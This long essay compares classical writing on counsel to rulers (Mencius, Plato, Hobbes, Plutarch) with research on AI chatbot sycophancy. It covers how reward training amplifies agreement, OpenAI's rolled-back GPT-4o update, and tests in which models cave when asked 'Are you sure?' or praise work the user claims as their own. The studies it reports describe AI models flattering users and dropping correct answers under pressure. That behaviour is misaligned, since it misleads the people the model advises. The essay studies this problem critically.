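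Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, had a more practical argument. In *《孟子》(二)中·英对照版*, a bilingual edition of his book, he says that objecting to a ruler's appointments or criticizing his policies is not enough. Only a great man can correct what is wrong in the ruler's mind, but once he does, the kingdom is settled. A king who gives up this war because of the snow will want a different one next year, so an adviser who corrects only his plans will never finish.

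Mencius overstates the importance of a ruler's character when he says that if the ruler is benevolent, everything he does will be benevolent. A benevolent king still needs his general and his treasurer, because he might invade a neighbouring state to free its people from a bad ruler and get half of them killed through incompetence.

Mencius also used the treasurer's sort of argument. In Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang I*, King Hui of Liang greets him by asking what advice he has brought to profit the kingdom. Mencius asks why the king must speak of profit, and says that his only topics are benevolence and righteousness. He then argues that if the king seeks profit, everyone below him will too, and that great nobles who already hold a tenth of a kingdom will murder their king to get the rest. In Chinese Text Project's *Li Lou I*, he says that rulers without benevolence lose their thrones,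 and compares people who fear ruin but enjoy being cruel to people who hate being drunk but keep drinking.

He presumably argued this way because a king who does not yet care about righteousness needs some other reason to listen. But a king convinced only by the danger from his nobles may go back to seeking profit as soon as he has disarmed them.

Xunzi, a Confucian of the following century, had a view of human nature that gives rulers more need of moral advisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* explains that Mencius found the beginnings of goodness in everyone's heart, while Xunzi thought that people do harm when they follow their inborn desires without reflection, and that they become good through teachers and ritual. A tutor who follows Mencius can therefore appeal to something the king already feels, but one who follows Xunzi has to train the king, which few people dare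 to do.

*Way of the Son*, a chapter of Xunzi's book hosted by the Chinese Text Project, ranks obedience to superiors as middling conduct. The highest conduct is to follow the Way (the right moral order) rather than the ruler, and righteousness rather than one's father. A good son disobeys when obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or make him behave like an animal. The treasurer could justify disobedience by pointing to danger, but the tutor would have to point to disgrace or brutish conduct. The chapter does not justify disputing every order, because a son who disobeys when he could properly have obeyed is not acting as a son.

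Xunzi applied his view to a real conqueror. He acknowledged the power of the state of Qin, but thought it lacked moral advisers who could save its ruler from self-defeating greed and aggression. Qin conquered all its rivals by 221 BC, and its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. A general who predicted defeat would have been wrong, but an adviser could have correctly warned that the conquests would not last. Even so, a king might reasonably have thought fifteen years of ruling all China worthwhile, and an adviser to such a king could object only to the aim itself.

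### Plato's doctor goes to Syracuse

Plato's view in *The Seventh Letter* implies that the general should not have helped at all. Plato says that a doctor whose patient lives unhealthily must first get him to change his way of life. If the patient refuses, a real doctor stops advising him, and only a spineless one carries on. Likewise, an adviser may help a well-run government with details. But some rulers have left the right path, threaten to kill anyone who tries to change their government, and ask only for the easiest way to get what they want. Plato calls an adviser who stays to help them unmanly.

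On this view the general should not even mention the snow. His silence would keep him from helping with the wrong, but 10,000 soldiers who never chose the war may freeze in the passes. In *Utopia*, Thomas More's character similarly argues for staying at court to make bad decisions a little less bad. Plato's rule is more convincing when the advice would only make the wrong easier to commit than when it would also save lives.

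Plato asks less courage of an adviser. He would not volunteer advice to a man who had not asked for it or clearly would not follow it, even his own son. In his own city, a wise man should criticise a bad policy only if his words are likely to be heeded and unlikely to get him killed. Otherwise he should keep quiet and pray. Foucault uses Plato before Dionysius as his example of a philosopher who risks his life to tell a tyrant the truth, but under the letter's rule most people in that position could stay silent.

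Dionysius the Younger inherited Syracuse in 367 BC. Dion, his relative by marriage and an admirer of Plato, hoped to turn him into a philosopher and persuaded him to invite Plato. In the letter, Plato says he went largely because he would have been ashamed to think himself a man of mere words. By his account, he and Dion urged the young tyrant to master himself and make loyal friends, which he badly needed to do. They did not say this plainly because it was not safe. In Plato's *Letter Seven*, a newer translation, they were "speaking in riddles".

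They told Dionysius plainly that if he became wise and temperate, and resettled the ruined cities of Sicily under good laws, he would make his father's empire many times larger and subdue the Carthaginians more completely than an earlier ruler, Gelon, had. Like Mencius, Plato recommended virtue by its rewards, in this case conquest. A tyrant who understood that promise but not the advice given as a riddle would have been more ready to go to war.

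About four months after Plato arrived, Dionysius accused Dion of plotting to seize the throne and sent him away in a small boat. Dionysius begged Plato to stay and lodged him in the citadel, from which no captain would take Plato without orders. Dionysius was also very eager for Plato to praise him more than he praised Dion. He could have earned that praise by studying philosophy, but he avoided the lessons because Dion's enemies had told him they were a trap.

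On a later visit, Plato told Dionysius how much work philosophy takes, to see whether this would excite him or put him off. He thought this test well suited to tyrants. Dionysius replied that he already knew the most important points, and Plato heard that Dionysius afterwards wrote a handbook on the subject. Plato recommends the test partly because a pupil who fails it can blame only himself, which also protects the teacher from blame.

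Once Dionysius had lost Syracuse, Plato could advise openly instead of in riddles. In the *Eighth Letter* (English translation on Perseids), he urges those "rushing after despotic power" to turn back and become kings who obey the laws.

Scholars dispute whether Plato wrote these letters. Wikipedia's *Seventh Letter* dates the longer one, if genuine, to the year or so after Dion's murder in 353 BC. Whoever wrote it, the letter defends Plato's conduct, so the admission about riddles is more believable because it does him little credit.

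### Hobbes's narrower adviser

In *Of Counsell*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines counsel as advice justified by its benefit to the person who receives it. A man who commands says "do this" and gives no reason except his own will, so Hobbes infers that he wants some benefit for himself.

For Hobbes, it follows that nobody is obliged to take counsel. If a man ignores it, the harm is his own, and if he promises to follow it, it becomes a command. Nobody has a right to be another man's counsellor either, because anyone who demands the position must want to learn the man's plans or gain something else for himself. A ruler who asks for advice cannot fairly punish the answer, provided that it addresses the matter under debate. A tutor whose king asks what he thinks of the war may therefore condemn it, but this rule doesn't protect him if the king asked only which pass to use.

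Hobbes also sets conditions for a good counsellor. The counsellor's interests must not conflict with those of the person he advises. He must argue clearly, without metaphors that stir the passions or conclusions drawn only from examples and the authority of books. He should advise only on business he has long practised and thought about. In foreign affairs he must know the letters, intelligence and treaties, which he can see only if the ruler lets him. The tutor meets these conditions poorly, because he has probably quoted Homer as an authority and has not read the ambassadors' reports, which may show that the supposedly harmless neighbour is hiring troops.

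The decision belongs to the ruler. In *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a sovereign must never give up the power to make war and peace on his own authority, and that he answers to God alone for the safety of his people. Hobbes had seen what happened when advisers claimed more than the right to advise. *Counsel, Command and Crisis* (2015) places his distinction between counsel and command beside the work of Henry Parker, who wrote for Parliament during the English Civil War. Parker held that Charles I ought to follow the advice of Parliament, which was by tradition the king's great council, but by Hobbes's definition, advice that a king has to follow is a command.

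Hobbes lets advisers question a ruler's aims as well as his means. He counts "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poore; and follow me" as counsel, though it thoroughly criticises the listener's aims, because the reason given is the listener's own treasure in heaven. Hobbes restricts the reasons a counsellor may give much more than the topics he may raise, so the tutor can speak about the king's character if he shows that it is hurting the king.

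The tutor can also speak about the king's subjects, because Hobbes says that the good of the sovereign and the good of the people cannot be separated, and that a ruler with weak subjects is himself weak. It is harder for him to argue on behalf of the people beyond the mountains. Hobbes thinks that natural law binds rulers in their dealings with one another, but that its only court is the conscience, where God reigns. The tutor can remind the king that he will have to answer to God for the war. But if the king fears neither God nor his own conscience, and the war will do him no harm, a counsellor who keeps to Hobbes's definition has no argument left. Plutarch's friend would still refuse to help, because the war would wrong the people beyond the mountains.

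### What if the counsellor is mistaken?

An adviser who criticises the king's aims may have mistaken moral views himself. According to Foucault, the Greeks hardly considered that a frank speaker might be wrong.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that anyone who tests whether a soul is living rightly needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness. Demulder, in *The philosopher coming out of the corner*, takes this to mean that the person must have all three. Some people lack the knowledge, others have it but do not care about the listener, and others have both but are too ashamed to speak. An adviser may therefore be brave and wish the king well but still be ignorant.

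Socrates also proposes checking his views against an opponent's. He chooses Callicles, who has just said that philosophy is for boys and that the strong may take what they please, and says that if Callicles comes to agree with him, they will have reached the truth. The check fails because Callicles stops saying what he thinks. He answers first to keep his argument consistent and later only to please Gorgias. A king could still use this check by having the tutor argue with a courtier who wants the war. If even the courtier concedes that the neighbour has kept every treaty, the king has learned something, though this does not show that the war is wrong.

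Other ways of checking advisers are less useful when the advice concerns a ruler's aims or character. Hobbes says that the best signs of skill in any art are long practice and constant good results. A king who loses a battle can learn that his general was right about the passes, but he can't learn from the result whether the war was just.

Mencius himself had to defend his advice about a war of conquest. A minister of the state of Qi asked him privately whether the neighbouring state of Yan might be attacked, and he said yes, because its king had improperly given away his throne. Qi invaded in about 314 BC and ruled so harshly that the people of Yan rebelled. When someone asked Mencius whether he had advised the war, he said no, because the minister had asked only whether Yan might be attacked, not who was fit to attack it. This is a weak defence for a man who thought an adviser should correct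 the ruler's mind, since he could have considered why the minister was asking.

Moral advice can also push a reluctant king into a war. In 1146 the abbot Bernard of Clairvaux preached to Conrad III of Germany about what the king owed Christ, and persuaded him to join the Second Crusade, which was a disaster.

Still, the general and the treasurer may be mistaken too, and nobody concludes that they should keep quiet. The king loses little by hearing the tutor, because he keeps the decision. The tutor can help by separating what he knows, for example that the neighbour has broken no treaty, from his judgement that ambition is a bad reason to kill people. He should also ask to see the ambassadors' reports. If the neighbour is not arming, a king who wrongly delays the war can usually fight it next year, but he cannot undo the deaths from a war he wrongly starts. If the neighbour is arming, delay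 may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

### Is he recommending himself?

Dio Chrysostom, a Greek orator, wrote four speeches on kingship that scholars generally agree he intended for the Roman emperor Trajan. In them he explains why an emperor needs true friends. *Looking for a Few Good (Provincial) Men*, a 2014 conference paper, compares him with Cicero and Pliny, who had made the more powerful friend responsible for preventing flattery. Pliny praised Trajan for doing this by bringing himself down to his subordinates' level. Dio says instead that some people are flatterers by nature, however well the emperor behaves, and hints that many of them are already at court. Trajan should therefore look for virtuous men in the provinces. The paper shows how well this explanation suited Dio, who fit that description himself.

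Xunzi's diagnosis of Qin is open to the same suspicion, since the moral advisers he said it lacked were men like himself. Hobbes thought that a counsellor who presses his advice hard is after his own benefit, and is corrupt even if the advice is good, like a judge who takes a reward for a just sentence.

That goes too far. The tutor may raise his voice because the army leaves on Tuesday and little time is left. An ambitious man can also give sound advice, and Dio could be right about Trajan's courtiers even if he wanted one of their places. His ambition is a reason to check the advice with somebody who gains nothing from it. The king might also ask the adviser to name three other people who would do the job equally well. Dio's argument would still hold if he could name other honest provincials.

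Refusing rewards is better evidence. Plato says he turned down the honours and wealth that Dionysius offered him to side with him and make Dion's exile look respectable. But this is Plato's own account, and a man may give up money for the sake of his reputation.

### Does the adviser end up ruling?

The general influences only the choice of a pass, but a tutor who changes what the king wants affects every decision the king makes afterwards. Dion's enemies warned Dionysius of this, saying Dion hoped the young tyrant would be so enchanted by culture that he would neglect his government, leave it to Dion and lose it.

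Plato calls the charge against Dion a slander, yet he also writes that by teaching Dion he had been working toward the end of the tyranny without knowing it. Dion came back from exile and overthrew Dionysius by force. The Syracusans then believed the same accusation, that Dion wanted to be their tyrant, and men he had trusted helped to murder him. Dion's revolt does not prove that he had plotted from the start, because Dionysius had driven him to extremes by exiling him, but it does show that Dionysius's fear was not foolish.

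The best reply is that persuasion differs from rule if the king knows what he is being asked to change, can hear the other side and can say no. Plato's riddles do not meet these conditions, because Dionysius could not weigh a criticism that his advisers had hidden from him. An adviser who wants to change a ruler's character therefore has more reason to speak plainly than one who wants to change his route, but doing so also puts him in more danger.

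Nearly all the surviving writing on this dispute comes from the counsellors' side. Plato, Mencius, Xunzi, Plutarch and Dio all advised powerful men or hoped to. Dionysius's account of Plato's visits does not survive, and few books survive by tutors who realised they had given a king bad moral advice. When a ruler ignored their advice, philosophers had good reason to remember him as a fool or a tyrant.

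The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius left a rare account of such advice from the ruler's side. In the first book of his *Meditations* he thanks Rusticus, who taught him philosophy, for making him see that his character needed correction and treatment. He adds that he was often angry with Rusticus but is glad he never did anything he would have regretted. Rusticus had begun teaching him before he became emperor, however, so his gratitude is better evidence for educating a prince early than for confronting a king who has already called up his army.

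## Do AI systems flatter the people they advise?

Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots for advice about money, illness, jobs and the law. OpenAI's ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to the economists Conlon and Schwardmann in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or affirms a user even though the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it.

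Current AI models flatter the people they advise, and researchers can measure it. It is much less clear whether this makes their advice harmful, since one large experiment found that a sycophantic chatbot made people's answers more accurate.

### How training can reward agreement

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines. The model writes answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and the developers adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

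Developers show human raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use it to score the millions of answers that people cannot score by hand.

AI systems can learn to agree with users who are mistaken. When a question contains a mistake, some raters will choose the answer that accepts it, because that answer seems kinder or because they share the mistaken belief. The reward model then gives agreeing answers higher scores, and training makes them more common.

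In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how far reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify sycophancy. In the usual method, if raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability *p*, the reward model sets the gap between the two answers' scores to the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). Idealised training then multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how hard the developers push for high scores.

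Suppose, with invented figures, that raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, so that the gap is about 0.41. The table gives the share of replies that agree with the user's mistake:

| | Before training | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer agreement 60–40 | 30% | 39% | 77% | 96% |
| Raters prefer correction 60–40 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| Raters prefer agreement 60–40, but the model rarely agrees at first | 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

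A mild preference among the raters can thus turn into almost constant agreement with the user. The bottom row illustrates another result from the paper, that training has little to amplify when the model already bases its answers on what it has learned, whatever the user believes.

Even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons, the scores can favour correction on average, because the method gives great weight to lopsided choices. This happens if raters favour the agreeing answer 55–45 in nine comparisons out of ten but reject it 99–1 in the tenth.

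Shapira and his co-authors tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken opinion to each. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

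This resembles Prendergast's yes-man model, with the raters in the boss's place. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since he will compare them with his own mistaken belief.

### What has changed since 2023

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five of the assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

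In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2, one of Anthropic's assistants, scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually beat the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings were not the whole cause.

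Newer models have replaced those five assistants, and later research has narrowed the explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, point out that an adviser ought to agree with a user who is right. They re-examined three collections of human ratings and checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In most comparisons, the two answers being rated were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the other, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user was right.

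The margins behind these averages vary widely. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models and vote, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or personal claims. In Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries meant to capture diverse values, the margin on such claims was slightly negative. This fits the amplification argument, since training can magnify a bias on some questions even if raters show little bias overall. It also suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy by changing who rates the answers and how they collect the ratings.

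Developers now use models as well as human raters to score answers. The models judge answers against written criteria, and criteria based on virtues such as empathy or social harmony can reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on criteria that emphasised such virtues, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when they trained it on criteria that played them down. They had picked virtues likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows a possible cause but not how common it is.

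Sycophancy can pass from one model to another through text that contains no obvious flattery. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model can become much more sycophantic if a more sycophantic model wrote all the "good" answers in its training data and a less sycophantic one wrote all the "bad" answers. This can happen even when the two sets of answers look alike, so developers may not be able to solve the problem by deleting flattering examples.

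### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of AI sycophancy began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

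OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra reward. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to check it.

Before the launch, the new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy to check this. It went with the users' approval and launched. A week later OpenAI said this was "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over bad behaviour, even when users seemed happy.

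OpenAI had made a mistake familiar from royal courts by trusting the people who were pleased over the few who were uneasy. But ChatGPT's flattery could reach far more people than that of a courtier advising one king. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, and the company had finished releasing the update in two days.

### Plutarch's tests on a chatbot

Plutarch's ruler could pretend to change his mind only a few times before his courtiers suspected a trap. A researcher can put the opposite view to the same model in a new conversation any number of times, because the model has no record of earlier conversations unless its developers have given it a memory.

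To run this test on a large scale, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions. One decision was how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and the user leans towards sending little in one message and a lot in the other. They sent all 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies, as well as to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no clear rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

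An adviser can have good reason to change its advice when it learns which way a user is leaning. Someone who leans towards keeping his $3 has shown something about what he wants, and a sensible friend might start from that.

The evidence is more damning when a question has a correct answer. After an assistant answered correctly, Sharma and colleagues replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Accuracy also fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even if he added that he was really not sure, though GPT-4's accuracy fell less than that of the other models.

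Plutarch also recommended making an absurd suggestion as a test. The 2023 experiments did something similar with 15 famous poems that all the assistants could attribute correctly. When a user credited one of the poems to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often went along with the mistake. One analysed a poem by John Donne, who died in 1631, as the work of Sylvia Plath, who was born three centuries later. Because the assistant could identify the real poet, this is better evidence of sycophancy than an ordinary error would be. Still, the user asked for an analysis, not the author's name, and a polite human expert might also have let the mistake pass.

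To test for praise of poor work, the same researchers asked AI assistants to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematical problems. The assistants were more positive if the user said he had written the piece or liked it, and more negative if he said he disliked it. Since the text was identical each time, its quality could not explain the difference. This resembles Plutarch's question of whether a man is praising what you did or praising you. But the test does not show which comments were fair, and an assistant that praised every bad poem equally would pass it.

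The last test is to describe a quarrel to a chatbot from one's own side, then start a new conversation and describe it as one's opponent would. Plutarch's flatterer says "punish" to an angry man. A chatbot has only the angry person's account of the other party, so it may give a reasonable opinion based on a one-sided story. If it takes the opponent's side in the second conversation, its first verdict was unreliable.

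Tests from 2026 also suggest that a model may agree more when it knows more about the user. The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages for invented characters and tried them on 14 models. Each message was designed to tempt a model into agreeing with the character. Inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points when a profile of the character came directly before the message. It also rose when the message followed an earlier conversation, even one with a different character, but fell slightly after a long piece of neutral analysis. Bacon had warned kings against counsellors who study their master's character more than his business. Companies now sell this familiarity as a convenience, because users don't have to explain themselves every time to a chatbot that remembers them.

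### What exactly are researchers measuring?

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on sycophancy and identifies five ways of measuring it. Some researchers describe an invented user to the model and check whether its answers shift towards that user's presumed opinions. Others ask the model "Are you sure?", put misleading words into the question, or show it a picture with a false description. Some have a second model judge whether the first is sycophantic.

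Each method can measure something other than sycophancy. A model that explains tax differently to an accountant and a teenager is adapting to them, as a good teacher would. One that drops a correct answer when the user says "Are you sure?" may be unreliable enough to drop it after any interruption. A model used as a judge has its own biases. The methods also use different definitions of sycophancy, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

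The review's main criticism is that none of these studies asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic, even though sycophancy means trying to win somebody's approval. It recommends more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that leave people out.

Several later studies meet part of this criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their automatic ratings agreed well with those of human assistants. The Meta researchers' automatic judge matched about 92% of people's labels on 398 examples. They also separated deserved agreement from undeserved. This matters because if a user makes 100 claims and 80 are true, an honest adviser will agree 80 times, and a researcher who counts only agreement will mistake him for a flatterer.

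### What it does to the people advised

The most worrying results concern quarrels, politics and personal troubles. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a past conflict than people who talked to an AI set up to avoid sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison does not show whether people would have been more willing to make amends if they had talked to no AI.

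In another 2025 study, *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues examined four highly divisive political issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, models instructed to be sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes shifted people's attitudes, but standard models had no effect.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

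By the end, users of the affirming chatbot were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as before but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. Plutarch's flatterer has to slander a man's real friends to get rid of them, whereas the chatbot seems to have made friends a little less satisfying by being easier to talk to.

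The effects were small. Affirmation did not reduce people's intellectual humility or clearly raise their opinion of themselves. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who discussed it with a neutral one. This does not contradict Cheng's result, which concerned willingness to make amends rather than blame, and compared sycophantic AI with a chatbot that deliberately avoided sycophancy.

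When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the affirming one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### When a sycophantic adviser helps

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests the opposite. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of the 30 decisions, which included dividing money, saving, forecasting profits and working out a tax bill. Most of the decisions affected what they earned. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. They then talked for about three minutes to either a standard chatbot or one with extra instructions to make them feel confident in their leaning. For some decisions, they talked to no one. Then they made their final choice.

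The standard chatbot was sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, and it flattered people on every kind of decision. The economists tested whether it would drive people with opposite leanings further apart. Of 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82% thought it would.

Talking with the standard chatbot brought the two groups' choices closer together. Without a chatbot, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices normally spread). With the chatbot, the gap was about 0.22 smaller. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, and only one, about what to pay for coffee, showed even weak evidence that it grew. Where there was a right answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more confident in their choices.

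The extra sycophancy undid most of this. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the gap between the two groups was no longer clearly different from the gap without a chatbot. Confidence rose by more than with the standard version, while errors seem to have fallen by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. A ruler should fear this combination, because he would feel surer of a judgement that had improved less.

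The economists think the standard chatbot helped because it also told people things they had overlooked. Someone who leans one way has probably missed an argument for the other, so one objection may matter more than several arguments he had already thought of. The effect depended on what the chatbot said, so extra thinking time does not explain it. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect better than flattering language did, so leaving out objections may do more harm than paying compliments.

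The king's adviser from the earlier example shows how a flatterer can be useful. The king alone was right 60% of the time, and an honest adviser 80%. Suppose an adviser repeats the king's hunch in half of all cases and honestly reports his evidence in the other half. A king who always follows him will be right 70% of the time, which is better than he would do alone but worse than he would do with an honest adviser. When the two agree, they are right 69% of the time, but a king who believes the adviser is always honest will think they are right 86% of the time.

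### Can all these results be right?

The findings are mostly compatible because the studies made different comparisons. In the economists' experiment, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 with no chatbot, about 0.81 with the standard one and about 1.00 with the more sycophantic one. The extra sycophancy pushed people apart, but the standard chatbot, which was also sycophantic, brought them closer together than having no chatbot did. Cheng's study compared a more sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, as the economists did with their two chatbots.

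The subject of the advice also matters. A chatbot helping with a tax problem has the tax rates and can correct a mistake, but in a quarrel it has only the user's story, so it has fewer facts to offset its agreement. People also have more pride at stake in a quarrel than in a choice about lotteries. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-esteem is involved.

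They also measured choices that people made within minutes, while Ibrahim's team measured feelings and habits over weeks. A chatbot could help someone with his tax return and still, over the following weeks, make him enjoy his brother's company less.

The results on what users want seem harder to reconcile. Most of Ibrahim's participants chose the affirming chatbot, but the economists' participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and enjoyable. However, the economists' standard chatbot was already sycophantic, and their participants were solving problems, whereas Ibrahim's were seeking support and could compare affirmation with strict neutrality. People may like flattery only up to a point. If so, companies have little reason to make their models ever more sycophantic or to make them frank.

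Even so, the economists' finding doesn't justify AI advice in general. Bringing two groups closer together helps only if the truth, or what suits them, lies somewhere between their positions, and for most of the 30 decisions no one can say whether it does. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, but it was modest and came from problems with known answers, where rulers have the least need for a frank adviser.

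### Can a program without motives flatter?

Plutarch and Aristotle both define a flatterer as someone who wants something and pretends to be a friend. Du, Xie and colleagues, who study communication, argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) that a language model has no such intention. It seeks no promotion and has no rank to protect, and its agreement results from its training. The word "sycophancy" suggests a motive. Batzner and colleagues trace the word to the Athenian *sykophantes*, who made false accusations for his own advantage and so differed from the *kolax*, or flatterer.

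OpenAI nonetheless wrote as if the model had motives. Its first notice about GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Strictly, only someone hiding a real opinion can be disingenuous. The poems come closest to this, because the assistants could name the right poet when someone asked. But a program can contain the right answer and fail to produce it without wanting to deceive anyone.

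An AI system that flatters may resemble Aristotle's obsequious man, who is pleasant to everyone with no further aim. Plutarch's shadow, which nods whenever he does, is a closer match. The company that trains the model gains from pleased users, so the flatterer's motive might be found there. But OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, which suggests that it had rewarded the wrong thing rather than set out to flatter.

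The missing motive makes little difference at first to the person who takes the advice, since a wrong answer misinforms him just as badly when nobody meant to please him. Knowing that the praise comes from a machine may not protect him either. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt better and rated a computer more highly after it flattered them, even when they recognised that the praise was insincere or inaccurate.

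A flatterer's motive matters more when the person being advised tries to stop the flattery. John of Salisbury and Erasmus wanted to frighten flatterers, which would not work on a program. A program's criticism is also weaker evidence of good will than a human adviser's, because the program loses nothing by criticising. A chatbot may challenge people only because somebody instructed it to, like a devil's advocate who has to object to every plan.

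Some remedies for flattery work better on a chatbot than on a courtier. According to Du and colleagues, a chatbot mostly agrees with opinions the user has already revealed, so Bacon's advice to hide one's own preference should help. A courtier can guess a ruler's preference from years of past decisions, but a chatbot has no such record in a new conversation without a stored profile. The user can also test the chatbot by putting the opposite view to it, whereas testing an honest friend this way might offend him.

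A ruler who consults a chatbot loses one of the oldest protections against flattery, which is that other people at court can see the flatterer at work. His conversations with the chatbot usually have no witnesses. He also cannot learn anything from how his adviser speaks to the servants, as Plutarch's king could, because the chatbot agrees with them too.

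## Would an AI adviser be frank with a ruler?

Several heads of government and ministers have said they ask chatbots for advice. Few have shown anyone the conversations, so the evidence is mostly interviews, one public quarrel in South Korea, and a few laboratory tests.

### Who asks, and about what

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes him as asking what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite". The second question is a good one for a ruler because it invites disagreement, though it also asks the chatbot to play devil's advocate.

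Kristersson's spokesman told critics that no sensitive information went into the chatbot, according to *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of a Guardian report. Withholding it protects state secrets but weakens the advice. Hobbes thought that nobody could advise on foreign affairs without seeing the letters and treaties, and a public chatbot doesn't have access to them.

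When Peter Kyle was Britain's technology secretary, he used ChatGPT for policy advice and asked it which podcasts he should appear on. His successor, Liz Kendall, and her AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, do not use chatbots for ministerial business, according to a freedom of information request reported in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 how he used AI, he said that he did use it but didn't want to tell them how. Senator Tommy Tuberville has been more open, and says he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare. The Korea Times reports both remarks in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026).

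A ruler who never uses a chatbot may still get its advice through staff. Kendall's department expects its officials to use AI. The US Senate allows its members to use three chatbots for official work, and its memo lists briefing material and talking points among the uses for one of them, according to Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools*. Suppose an aide whose minister favours a canal asks a chatbot for the best case for canals. The minister reads a well-argued brief and takes it for the department's independent view. This is the old problem of the governor whose staff all predict a good harvest, except that the minister cannot tell from the brief what the aide asked.

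### The president who asked Gemini

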